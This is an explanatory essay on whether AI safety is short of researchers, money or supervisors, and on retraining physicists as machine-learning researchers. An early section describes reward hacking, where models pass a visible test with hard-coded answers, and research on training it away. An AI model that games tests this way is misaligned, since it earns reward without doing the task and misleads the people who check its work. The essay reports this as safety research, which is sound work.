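# Talent shortages in AI safety and the retraining of physicists and other scientists as machine-learning researchers

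## The case for retraining scientists to work on AI safety

AI safety research is technical work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by testing, understanding or correcting their behaviour. Most of it belongs to machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Safety researchers work at frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), universities, nonprofits and a few government institutes. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that there were only about 300 of them in 2022, and many of the field's backers think it is still short of skilled people. For about ten years, some of these backers have proposed teaching machine learning to scientists who already know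 how to do research, especially physicists.

Some safety researchers do theoretical work, proving theorems or reasoning about systems that nobody has built yet. 80,000 Hours finds more openings in empirical research, where people run experiments on existing models, and the proposal to retrain scientists is mostly about empirical work.

### One small project, from question to paper

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training shows the network many examples and adjusts the parameters so that its output moves closer to each one. In a late stage of training, called fine-tuning, companies use a smaller set of examples to teach a particular skill. This causes problems when the examples also teach something else. Suppose a company trains a model to write code and counts an answer as good if it passes a test. Some answers will pass by cheating.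 If the exercise is to add up a list of numbers, and the test checks that 1, 2 and 3 make 6, a program that always returns 6 will pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model gets the reward without doing the task.

The obvious fix is better tests, but these cost money and may be impossible to write for hard tasks. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could train on the flawed examples without learning to cheat. They kept the bad answers but changed each request to explicitly ask for a bad answer.

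A second group was testing the same idea at the same time. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) took short maths questions and rewrote all the answers in capitalised Spanish. (The two groups' papers share a name, which Tan suggested after the groups learned of each other.) A model trained on these examples then answered every question in capitalised Spanish, even those unrelated to maths. Next, they put the line "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example. After this training, the model replied in English when the line was removed, but still often used capitals. They tentatively suggest that the line already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general habits.

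For the cheating problem, Wichers and colleagues used a public collection of short programming exercises. Each exercise came with one visible test, and each training answer hard-coded the value needed to pass it. They added an instruction to every exercise to write code that would work on the visible test and fail on everything else. They then fine-tuned Qwen 2, an open model with about seven billion parameters, five times with different random seeds, so that the result would not depend on one lucky run. To score the trained model, they gave it new exercises without the added instruction and ran its code on the visible test and two hidden ones. They counted code that passed all three as correct and code that passed only the visible test as a hack.

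Much of the work in such a project goes into ruling out less interesting explanations. To test whether any change of wording between training and testing would have had the same effect, the team also trained with irrelevant instructions, such as one not to write in C#, and these did much worse. Leaving the training unchanged and asking for honest code afterwards also did worse. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training, even though every example it had trained on was a cheat. They think this is probably because the cheating answers still taught it proper code syntax and how to follow instructions.

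The team then repeated the exercise with flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and reported limits as well as successes. The method requires knowing the bad behaviour in advance. In the flattery experiments, swapping the word "behave" for "respond" in one instruction removed most of its effect. Two of the six models tested became more likely to misbehave when a user asked them to. The team tried only fine-tuning on fixed examples, not reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

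The paper has eleven authors. Wichers ran the experiments in all four main settings and wrote the first draft, Ebtekar worked out the theory, three others had built an early proof of concept, and two gave advice on ideas and experiments. The remaining four advised and guided the project throughout. The affiliations include Anthropic, the nonprofit Redwood Research and two training programmes for newcomers, the Anthropic Fellows and MATS. So this small project, fairly typical of a newcomer's work, took up the time of at least four advisers.

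### The working week

Until recently, someone like Wichers planned the week around how long experiments took to run. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, an experienced supervisor advises new collaborators to start an experiment in the evening, read the results in the morning, and spend the day choosing and coding the next one. Experiments should take no more than about sixteen hours, because longer ones interrupt this daily cycle. Once a week the researcher meets the supervisor for half an hour to an hour and proposes next steps. Writing the paper takes another two to four weeks or more, partly because it reveals missing experiments. The supervisor also gives rough weights for what makes a good collaborator: 70 per cent for getting ideas to work quickly (45 percentage points of that for speed of implementation), 20 per cent for steering the project, and the rest for clear communication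 and being a good colleague.

AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, have since taken over much of the daytime part of the loop. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* (2026) describes a researcher's good day. An idea becomes a plan for one experiment. An agent runs the whole experiment on a rented processor while the researcher does something else, then returns a report, which the researcher reads, corrects and files. Several such loops can run at once. Reviewing the agent's work now takes more time than anything else, and the researcher checks only the parts that later work depends on. This is one enthusiast's account of a good day, so the average day is presumably messier. But agents now largely supply implementation speed, the skill that received almost half the marks in the older guide.

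### Engineers and scientists

AI safety employers have traditionally hired research engineers, who mainly build and run machine-learning experiments, and research scientists, who mainly choose research questions, design experiments and interpret the results. 80,000 Hours similarly distinguishes contributors, who carry out research, from leads, who propose projects and set direction. The great majority of leads have a doctorate, but contributors often don't need one.

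The line between scientist and engineer has blurred on Google DeepMind's safety team. In 2025 the team advertised separate posts for the two, but a year later it described a single role, "member of technical staff", open to people who lean either way. The team wants its researchers to be fairly skilled engineers, but it cares most about how productive they are with coding agents. It allows agents in every engineering interview and expects most candidates who refuse them to fail. Google still uses the research engineer title in some advertisements. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), for a post in London, lists as its minimum a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, three years in software or machine learning, and some time working with research teams. Rohin Shah, who leads the DeepMind team, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that its bottleneck is now implementation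 rather than ideas, which raises the demand for software engineers relative to machine-learning researchers. Anyone who proposes to retrain physicists therefore has to specify whether the training is for research or engineering.

### Safety and capabilities

Capabilities research is work whose purpose is to make AI systems more able, whatever its effect on safety. It is defined by its purpose because safety research uses the same methods, including the same fine-tuning runs and code, and often takes place in the same building. The results overlap as well. A technique that lets a model learn to program from many answers that cheat is a safety result, but it would also interest a company that only wanted a better programming assistant. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview that studying the inner workings of models often suggests ways to make them better or more efficient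 (Amodei and Midha, 2023, *Improving AI*).

A physicist who learns to run fine-tuning experiments has a skill that both safety and capabilities teams will pay for, and 80,000 Hours warns that people may well work in capabilities jobs while they gain experience. The experts it consulted disagree about whether that does harm.

### What a physics doctorate trains a person to do

Doctoral students in physics learn to decide which few quantities matter in a complicated system, write down a simplified model and work out what it predicts. Experimentalists also learn to build and calibrate apparatus, distinguish signal from noise and estimate the uncertainty in their results. Nearly all physics doctoral students write code for simulations or data analysis. They also spend years on a problem with no known answer. According to 80,000 Hours, the main benefit of a doctorate in general is probably this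 practice in setting and carrying out one's own research agenda, for four to six years and with very little supervision.

The training can last much longer. In *Physics to AI*, a theorist who now works on applied machine learning at Amazon says he spent five years as a doctoral student and six as a postdoctoral researcher, most of them on quantum field theory. His daily work had little in common with maintaining a particle detector. Smidt (2026), in *Physics Is Different*, stresses how much physics varies in scale, infrastructure and even standards of evidence. Physicists therefore have a range of skills, and a claim about one sort of physicist may not hold for another.

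### The argument and its five premises

The proposal predates most of the field. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed it with Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who later co-founded Anthropic. *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2016), Open Philanthropy's notes from the discussion, lists most of what people have tried since: fellowships, scholarships for physicists while they study machine learning, help with job interviews, a two-day conference and a summer programme for undergraduates. But Kaplan expected that physicists would be hard to persuade that research on AI risks was important, and thought they might ask why anyone was recruiting them rather than computer scientists.

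Amodei answered that question seven years later. In biology, he told Midha, a newcomer has to learn an enormous amount before contributing anything important, but in a young or fast-moving field such as AI, a talented generalist can often outperform the veterans, whose knowledge may even get in the way. He said physics was a pool of such talent, and that Anthropic had hired a number of physicists and had statistics showing that this worked, though he did not give the figures.

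*The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay that caused some argument among safety researchers, makes a different case for the same recruits. It argues that most safety researchers work on whatever is easy, and that the hard central problems need roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a "physics postdoc". It proposes recruiting people who already have that background, on the grounds that nothing replaces years of technical study, and letting them form their own community. On this view, their training in physics matters far more than the months they spend learning machine learning. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* asks whether mathematicians and physicists could be recruited in the same way as champion debaters were for one event. The organisers chose the debaters by their competition record, gave them two days of talks on AI safety, and then helped those who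 were interested with applications.

Behind the more common version, the one about months of retraining, stand five premises. It needs all of them. Someone who gives each four chances in five, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument about one chance in three. (They are matters of degree, and probably not independent, so the sum is only a warning against nodding along to each in turn.)

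1. More skilled researchers would help the field more than anything else it could buy. People who believe this call the field talent-constrained, meaning that it would gain more from one more skilled person than from the money that person costs. When yams, Jones and colleagues, of the MATS programme, interviewed 31 prominent people in AI safety in 2024, they heard that the safety teams of the largest companies had a long backlog of experiments and wanted experienced people to run them. The premise is false if something else runs out first, such as money, computing power or the time of the senior researchers who would have to guide the newcomers.

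2. Much of a physicist's research skill carries over to machine learning. Dan Roberts, a theoretical physicist who joined OpenAI, gives a reason in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*: the tight loop between theory and experiment in physics resembles the way people develop AI models. If good judgement about experiments turns out to be specific to a field, so that a physicist's instincts about magnets or galaxies are no guide to neural networks, this premise fails.

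3. The rest can be learned in months. 80,000 Hours reports that exceptionally talented people have moved into AI safety from other quantitative fields, "sometimes in less than a year". Coding agents may have shortened the syllabus further: in BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*, a training organisation tells newcomers to let AI write their experiment code. It would count against the premise if the ordinary good scientist, as opposed to the exceptional one, needed years to produce work that others in the field can use.

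4. Programmes can do this for many people, who then work on safety. A fellowship, the usual form, is a paid, fixed-term programme in which a newcomer does a research project under a mentor. The premise is false if the programmes mostly admit people who would have made the move anyway, if they cannot grow without the work getting worse, or if their graduates go off to do capabilities research.

5. The work of these people will still be needed when they are ready. A scientist who starts retraining now will be useful, if all goes well, some time next year, and AI systems have begun to do safety research themselves. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the model Claude outscored 28 human safety researchers at devising methods to correct faults in a model's behaviour. The humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing results, and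 Anthropic itself takes the outcome as support for a division of labour in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them. The premise fails if AI takes over the tasks that a newly retrained scientist could do before that scientist has finished learning to do them.

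## Whether AI safety is short of researchers, money or supervisors

Employers in every industry complain that they cannot find good people, so such complaints are weak evidence that AI safety lacks skilled researchers more than anything else. A stronger test is to offer the head of a safety team a choice between one more good researcher, with the salary already paid, and the same sum in cash. If good researchers were easy to find, she would take the cash, since she could use it to hire one or spend it on something else. She would choose the researcher only if the cash could not get her one, which would mean that her team is talent-constrained.

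The shortage can also be measured by how much cash an employer would accept instead of a researcher. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year and the employer would accept no less than $1 million, the shortage is severe. If she would accept $220,000, there is hardly any shortage. An economist would object that an employer who values a researcher at $1 million should offer a salary above $200,000, which would attract good candidates. This is sometimes right. An organisation that keeps losing candidates to better-paying companies is short of money, even if it describes the problem as a shortage of researchers. But when the skills take five years to acquire, a higher salary can't produce more people with them this year and can only move those people from one employer to another.

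### Other reasons a team cannot grow

A team lacks money if suitable candidates would accept the salary it offers but its budget is spent. It lacks supervisors if it has the budget and promising applicants, but its senior researchers already guide as many newcomers as they can. Large companies also often cap the number of staff in each department, so a team may have money, applicants and enough supervisors but no open post.

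A team that lacks supervisors would rather have a researcher than cash if the researcher is senior and can work alone. It would turn away a beginner, even a gifted one who cost nothing. The head of such a team can truthfully tell an interviewer that she is desperate for talent, and someone who runs a course for beginners can quote her accurately, even though she means senior researchers.

Such a team can attract hundreds of applicants for a post and still leave it empty. Suppose 400 people apply and eight of them could work unsupervised within weeks. The team's tests and interviews are quite good, and six of those eight pass, along with 39 of the other 392. Fewer than one in seven of the 45 who pass are therefore suitable, and a wrong pick would take up months of a senior researcher's time. Two of the six suitable people have better offers, nobody on the team has worked with the other four,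 and the post stays open. Perhaps sixty of the people the team rejected could have done the job after a year of guidance.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews about three years of posts and documents on hiring in the field. It cites anecdotes of openings for generalists, such as operations staff, that drew hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom met the organisation's expectations. It also notes that the results of even the best methods of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with later job performance.

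### What employers have reported since 2018

In Wiblin and Harris's *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018), a podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked whether people should earn money elsewhere and donate it to AI safety. Leike, who in March 2018 was a research scientist on DeepMind's small safety team, answered that the talent gap in technical work was so much larger than the funding gap that he would not worry about adding money. DeepMind wanted people who were excited about safety and had a doctorate in machine learning or equivalent experience, and there were too few of them. Leike cared less about the degree than about the research skills that come with it, and thought an undergraduate degree in physics was a fine start. This is the view of one researcher whose team was hiring, given on a podcast whose makers try to steer people into such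 jobs, but no later source compares the shortages of talent and money so directly.

Six years later, MATS staff spoke to each of their 31 interviewees for between half an hour and two hours and promised them anonymity. What yams and colleagues published is a "distilled consensus", so nobody outside can tell whether a given view came from twenty interviewees or two. They sort researchers into three types. An Iterator runs experiments quickly on an existing agenda and uses each result to choose the next. A Connector links experiments to theory and comes up with new agendas. An Amplifier knows enough to do research but is more useful managing people and projects, or communicating. The employers' priorities depended on the size and kind of organisation:

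| Type of organisation | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Small organisations usually form around one Connector's idea and want people to carry it out, so they have little use for a second person with big ideas. They start to need managers at around 20 staff. According to these interviews, the smallest organisations were also generally short of money, while the funders of independent researchers saw plenty of talented applicants and mainly wished more of them would work on established questions.

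A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, soon objected to the ranking. That team regarded managers as its most important hires and expected a lack of them to limit its growth. In reply, yams and colleagues said that a single manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so a team can need managers most and still need fewer of them. They added that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. That reply makes sense for a programme deciding whom to admit. But the marginal test is about the next hire, and if one manager makes room for five more people, the next hire should be the manager.

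Another reader compared asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Every survey of employers has this problem, because it cannot include organisations that nobody has founded yet, and existing ones have little reason to count the cost of training people who may leave for a competitor. Employers who can choose will nearly always prefer someone another organisation has already trained.

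In 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run leading organisations in the field, in policy as well as research. According to *Survey results*, 80,000 Hours' summary for its newsletter, they found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. Machine-learning researchers are not on the list, but the summary gives no counts and does not separate technical organisations from the rest, so it does not show that such researchers had become easy to find. Several respondents thought a short course or fellowship could give a talented person enough background to get hired, except in technical research. The newsletter goes to job hunters and links to a board with more than 300 vacancies, which may explain its encouraging tone.

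BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, an undated summary of talks with hiring managers, reports that the main difficulty was finding people who can own and lead work independently and who care deeply about the risks. It describes a research lead as someone with publications and collaborators who can take a study from question to publication. Few people have five years in AI safety, so employers would accept a strong record in similar work elsewhere. The organisations have fewer than 50 staff and cannot match the salaries of large technology companies, so pay may explain part of the shortage, as an economist would argue. BlueDot says the biggest barrier for capable people is lack of context, and recommends its own free 30-hour course to address it.

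At the end of 2025 MATS repeated its exercise. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, chosen to cover companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. This time MATS concluded that the main shortage was of supervisors. Talented juniors were arriving, but a senior researcher can guide only a few before quality suffers, even where there is money to hire more. Technical organisations had therefore become extremely selective and hired people who needed almost no supervision, typically those who could already set a research agenda. Some of the larger organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal limits on headcount stopped them.

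Because a bad hire is so expensive, these employers put the most trust in having worked with the candidate themselves or hearing from a colleague they know who has. One remarked that every professor calls their students brilliant. Even a three-month fellowship often doesn't show whether someone can work independently or only does well under close guidance. Some organisations nevertheless asked for four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four or five times as many people.

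Teichman's interviewees still mostly wanted Iterators, although a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments. By its own description, the report is a synthesis of impressions, and it gives no counts. A reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up and was told that nobody had formally checked. MATS has an interest in the outcome, since it trains and places researchers, and the report ends with an appeal for donations. But MATS mainly produces junior researchers and gains little by reporting that employers have no room for them, so this finding is more credible than most.

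The 2026 review adds figures for the queue. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, and between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows should finish such programmes this year. Many programmes also admit fewer people than they have places for. The acceptance rates come from the reviewer's own unpublished research. They also count applications, and one person can send many. Someone who applied to ten programmes with a 3 per cent chance at each, independently, would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one offer. (The chances are surely not independent, since programmes tend to like the same people, so the true figure is lower.)

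Programmes that reject 97% of applicants and still have empty places are not limited by the number of places. The rejected applicants may be too weak, or staff with thousands of applications to read may have only minutes for each and miss good people, which the review considers a real danger.

These six sources are not fully independent. 80,000 Hours produced two of them and MATS another two. BlueDot sells nothing but has a course to fill. The reviewer warns that, outside its pages on grantmaking, the review relies heavily on MATS and its co-director Ryan Kidd. The reviewer had also been in the field for only four months, and invited corrections. None of the sources reports how much money an employer would take in place of a hire. Still, descriptions of the person the field lacks have changed in a consistent direction. In 2018 it was someone with a doctorate in machine learning, in early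 2024 an experienced Iterator or a manager, and by late 2025 someone who could work alone and guide others. That is roughly what one would expect of a field that has recruited many beginners who have not yet had time to become senior.

### How many researchers there are

The newest headcount, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, dates from September 2025. It lists 68 active organisations doing technical work, with the equivalent of 620 full-time staff, and 45 doing policy, advocacy and similar work, with 489. It rounds the staff totals to 600 and 500, up from the same author's 2022 estimates of 300 and 100. A curve fitted to the technical figures since 2010 rises by 21 per cent a year, while the doubling from 300 to 600 works out at about 26 per cent a year.

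These figures are one person's guesses. The author found organisations with an AI search tool and ordinary web searches, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. Apart Research appears twice in the technical list, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. An employee of a Cambridge institute on the policy list wrote that only about a quarter of its 25 people worked on the relevant risks. An academic safety researcher made the more serious criticism that the list undercounts, because it covers people at organisations known for AI safety and misses those who do the same work elsewhere, for instance in ordinary university departments or in China. The author accepted this. The figures for companies also look low, at 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI.

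This year's 2,000 or more fellows outnumber the 600 technical staff by more than three to one. The staff count is poor, but even if the field is really three times as large, there is still more than one new fellow for every person already in it. At 21 per cent growth, the listed organisations would create about 130 posts in a year, plus however many open up when people leave. Some fellows will go to universities, start organisations or return to a doctorate, and the programmes report that most of their alumni stay in the field. But the count would have to be far too low for there to be a post for everyone, and it is more plausible that many fellows now compete for a few hundred openings.

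### Money, and the people who give it away

Leike's remark that money was not the problem looks truer for established organisations in 2026 than it did in 2018. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Redwood had ten researchers in the headcount. Unless Redwood has grown a good deal since, the grant would provide more than $700,000 per researcher a year even if it had to last five years. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects that if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public, new AI fortunes will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes.

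AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed in November at a value of $1.5 trillion, and that its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company plans to put another 5 per cent of its shares into a charitable fund, and matches gifts of shares by its 5,300 employees. One per cent of the founders' pledge, if given to AI safety in a single year, would exceed what the field's grantmakers now distribute annually, which the 2026 review puts in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

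Little of this money is available yet. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. The founders' pledge is voluntary and revocable (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and its value depends on the share price. In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calculated that the same pledge would be worth $37.8 billion. The pledge's value has tripled in eight months and could presumably fall as fast.

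The field's older funding carries the same risk, because its main donors also hold a good deal of AI stock. One question in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), raised for a strategy meeting in October, was how likely the frontier companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter had asked Claude, which estimated 10 per cent, but the commenter would have guessed higher. Another suggested that such a loss might not matter much, because safety funding would also be worth less if AI had stalled.

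An AI safety organisation can be short of money even during a funding boom, depending partly on its view of Anthropic. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests the dangerous capabilities of AI models, accepts nothing from AI companies or their executives and has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Anthropic's staff are also unlikely to want to fund a group that campaigns to pause AI development.

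For the rest, the problem is increasingly how to spend the money well. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety. Their teams are so busy that they pass over promising projects. A member of Coefficient Giving's technical team has written that when the team isn't doing something, it is often because nobody has had time to think about it. That team tripled its staff in a year, and Longview Philanthropy, another funder, grew from 4 grantmakers to 10. The reviewer guesses that neither could grow much faster without losing quality.

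Coefficient Giving has also begun to advertise for people to fund. Its *Project Tailwind* invites founders to start ambitious safety projects and refers to "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". A funder with more good proposals than it could support would have little need to advertise. But founders must be able to lead, and grantmaking also needs people who know the field well. A grantmaker told the reviewer that senior people's other work is usually too valuable to give up for grantmaking. The new money therefore raises demand for senior people. It could also raise the supply if nonprofits used it to match the salaries that keep experienced engineers in industry, but the number of people who know how to supervise safety research would take longer to increase.

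### How fast supervisors can multiply

Even the small inoculation-prompting project took time from four advisers. Supervision capacity is the number of newcomers experienced researchers can guide without the work getting worse. It is hard to measure across a field, but a small model with invented numbers can illustrate how it works.

Suppose 100 supervisors each train three juniors over a three-year cycle, and a third of those juniors then become supervisors. The first cycle produces 300 trained juniors, 100 of whom become supervisors. If nobody leaves, the number of supervisors doubles every three years, which is equivalent to growth of 26 per cent a year. In general, if each supervisor trains *k* juniors per cycle and a share *p* of them become supervisors, the number of supervisors is multiplied by 1 + *kp* each cycle. In this example, *kp* is 3 × 1/3, or 1.

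The number of applicants does not appear in the formula. If 600 trainees enter in the first cycle, there are still only 300 places with a supervisor, so the other 300 either wait or work without guidance. The model does not account for the few who will teach themselves. If the supervisors divide their time among all 600, each trainee gets half the attention, and the field gains only if the benefit of having more trainees outweighs the harm of supervising each one less.

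If each supervisor can manage four juniors instead of three, the first cycle yields 133 new supervisors and growth rises to about 33 per cent a year. After nine years there are about 1,270 supervisors, compared with 800 if each manages three juniors. This holds only if the juniors learn as much as before. If the share who become supervisors falls from a third to a quarter, *kp* is 4 × 1/4, which brings it back to 1 and removes the whole gain. Anyone who proposes larger groups therefore has to show that adding a fourth junior does not reduce how much the other three learn.

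One way to raise *k* is to divide up the supervisor's job. A research manager can hold the weekly meetings, notice when a project is stuck and help with the writing, leaving the senior researcher to judge the ideas. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds that research managers are especially hard to recruit and stresses that a good one need not be a great researcher. yams and colleagues estimate that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, which would make this the cheapest way to raise *k*.

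The model also helps to explain how fellowships could expand so quickly while jobs did not. A fellowship project lasts about three months, so a supervisor with three places could take twelve fellows a year. At that rate, 2,000 fellows would need about 170 supervisors, which is feasible but would take up perhaps a quarter of the technical staff in the headcount. Jobs last for years, so hiring the same 2,000 people as juniors, at three to a supervisor, would require about 670 supervisors at once, more than all the technical staff in the headcount. The bottleneck therefore comes after the fellowship, when fellows look for jobs.

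### Whether senior scientists shorten the queue

Whether retraining physicists would ease the shortage of supervisors depends on how long each one needs supervision and how likely each is to become a supervisor. In the model, a junior occupies a place for three years and then has a one-in-three chance of becoming a supervisor. Suppose an experienced scientist needs only one year of guidance and has an even chance. Three such scientists could use the same place in turn and would produce one and a half supervisors on average, 4.5 times as many. If a third of all places went to such people, the number of supervisors would grow by about 47 per cent a year instead of 26. But a scientist who needs the full three years and is no more likely than a junior to become a supervisor would need a higher salary without adding any more supervisors than a junior would.

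Some of what employers report supports the optimistic numbers. They want people who can lead work independently, and the managers who spoke to BlueDot would accept a track record from outside the field. According to yams and colleagues, Iterators have almost always proved themselves elsewhere first, often as very productive engineers or academics. The 2026 review concludes that new training programmes would still do a lot of good if they drew on more senior people or filled the remaining gaps in hiring. A few programmes have started to do so. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists the new Anthropic Residency, which pays experienced technical leaders to do research for six weeks to six months, and a fellowship for senior security professionals.

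Seniority in another field may not carry over to AI safety, however. A physicist with ten years of publications still lacks what employers value most, a recommendation from a colleague they trust in AI safety, and they discount glowing letters from famous physicists. Frontier companies also have jobs putting safety methods into their products, but these require years of software engineering and usually go to existing employees. yams and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to hire Connectors from outside, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by spending a lot of time doing it. If they are right, an eminent theorist who expects to arrive with a new agenda will be disappointed, at least for some years.

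Much of this depends on what "senior" means. Someone two years past a doctorate may have run many experiments but supervised nobody, and will probably need a mentor like any other newcomer, though perhaps for less time. A scientist who has led a group for ten years has chosen projects for students, rescued some projects and stopped others, which is most of an Amplifier's work. MATS found in 2024 that organisations often successfully hired Amplifiers who had little previous exposure to AI safety. So the scientists most likely to relieve the shortage may be those willing to manage other people's research, although most physicists who think of changing fields don't have that role in mind.

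A professor who redirects an existing group to AI safety helps even more, because the group's posts, students and some of its funding move too. The 2025 headcount includes one example, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark's group, with five people working on interpretability.

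## What carries over from physics to machine learning, and what does not

A senior physicist can relieve the shortage of supervisors only if her judgement about experiments carries over to machine learning. People who expect it to carry over tend to give one of two reasons, which have different implications for hiring. Dan Roberts, in Sequoia Capital's account of his views, thinks that the methods of physics apply to large machine-learning systems. If he is right, employers should want physicists in particular, and continue to want them. Dario Amodei thinks people know so little about AI that ability matters more than preparation. In that case, a gifted chemist or economist would do as well, and the outsider's advantage will shrink as the field matures.

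### Amodei's argument in steps

Amodei's argument starts by contrasting biology, which requires a long apprenticeship, with AI, which he considered young and fast-moving in 2023. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) support part of this in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They write that people still train neural networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice. But although the theory is young, trial and error has produced a good deal of practical knowledge. Someone who has trained hundreds of networks knows which settings make a run collapse and which published tricks don't work, even if no textbook covers it.

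His second step, that talented generalists can often beat the veterans, is a claim about the best newcomers, so it would be true even if the typical newcomer did badly.

Amodei gives a modest reason for looking for such people in physics. According to the conversation between Amodei and Midha, four of Anthropic's first seven co-founders had physics backgrounds, so the founders knew of "at least one pool of people" with a lot of raw talent. (Amodei himself studied physics as an undergraduate and neuroscience in graduate school.) This reason doesn't depend on what physicists learn, so founders with mathematics backgrounds could have made the same case for mathematicians.

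The last step is the track record. Anthropic has not published its statistics on the physicists it hired, so nobody outside knows what it counted as success or whom it compared them with. These physicists had also already passed Anthropic's tests. Suppose 1,000 physicists apply, the company hires 20, and 18 of them do well. A success rate of 90 per cent is good evidence that the company can recognise a promising physicist. It is no evidence about the other 980, and a programme that wants to retrain physicists in large numbers would have to draw mostly on people like them. (Founders who are physicists may also be unusually good at judging other physicists, or unusually kind to them.)

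According to Midha, Amodei also believed early on that enough physicists and a few infrastructure engineers in one room could outdo bigger and richer teams. The engineers were presumably included for skills the physicists lacked.

### The skills one by one

The table gives rough judgements about typical people with doctorates. Physics varies as much as Smidt describes, so there are many exceptions.

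| Skill | Theorist | Experimentalist |
|---|---|---|
| Linear algebra and probability | Strong | Strong, often with more statistics |
| Approximate models | Strong | Fair |
| Fitting noisy data | Varies a lot | Strong |
| Software engineering | Often weak | Fair, better after work in a large collaboration |
| Debugging training runs | Must learn it | Must learn it, but has hunted faults before |
| Research taste | Carries over in part | Carries over in part |

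The mathematics is the easy part. Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix and then applies a simple non-linear function. Training changes the parameters θ a little at a time, in the direction that reduces the loss L, a measure of how wrong the model is:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

In gradient descent, the learning rate η sets the size of each step. To a physicist, this looks like an object sliding downhill through thick syrup. A language model turns its scores s_i for possible next words into probabilities using p_i = exp(s_i/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T). This is Boltzmann's formula for how a gas spreads over energy levels, with the scores in place of negative energies, and machine-learning researchers also call T the temperature.

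Theorists are also good at replacing a complicated system with a simple one that behaves similarly, and Simon and colleagues show how closely the tools of the two fields match. Learning theorists study networks without the non-linear functions for the same reason physicists study the harmonic oscillator, which is that they can solve it exactly. They also imagine infinitely wide layers, much as physicists imagine infinitely many particles. But few employers are hiring for this skill. Most of the jobs are for people who run experiments, which Simon and colleagues say seldom depend on theory.

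The theorist's branch of physics may also matter. *Taking Census of Physics* (Battiston, Musciotto and colleagues, 2019) suggests that statistical mechanics transfers well to other fields because it applies to any system with a great many parts, and a neural network is such a system. It argues that particle and nuclear physicists have less room to explore other fields because they have to master large, long-running projects.

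An experimentalist's training in noisy data fits the actual jobs better. The inoculation-prompting team trained its model with five random seeds and then spent much of its effort ruling out mundane explanations, as physics laboratories ordinarily do. Neural networks are also unusually easy to measure. As Simon and colleagues point out, a researcher can record every parameter and every intermediate value, and the equations that govern training are known exactly because people wrote them. Experimentalists may have to unlearn patience, because when a result takes one night of computing, it is often better to run a rough version and look than to spend a month on the error bars.

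Many physicists write code only for themselves, to run until the paper is finished, while professional engineers write code that strangers will have to change. Coding agents have made this gap less important, but someone still has to notice when an agent's code does the wrong thing.

Mistakes are hardest to notice in a training run, because a network with a bug usually still learns. If a program accidentally shuffles the answers in one batch of examples out of ten, the loss still goes down, no error message appears, and the finished model is a bit worse than it should have been. An experienced researcher looks at the loss curve and feels that it should be lower. An experimentalist who once spent a month tracing a spurious signal to a badly earthed cable has the right temperament, but hasn't seen enough normal curves to recognise an odd one. Physics courses don't teach this skill to theorists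 or experimentalists.

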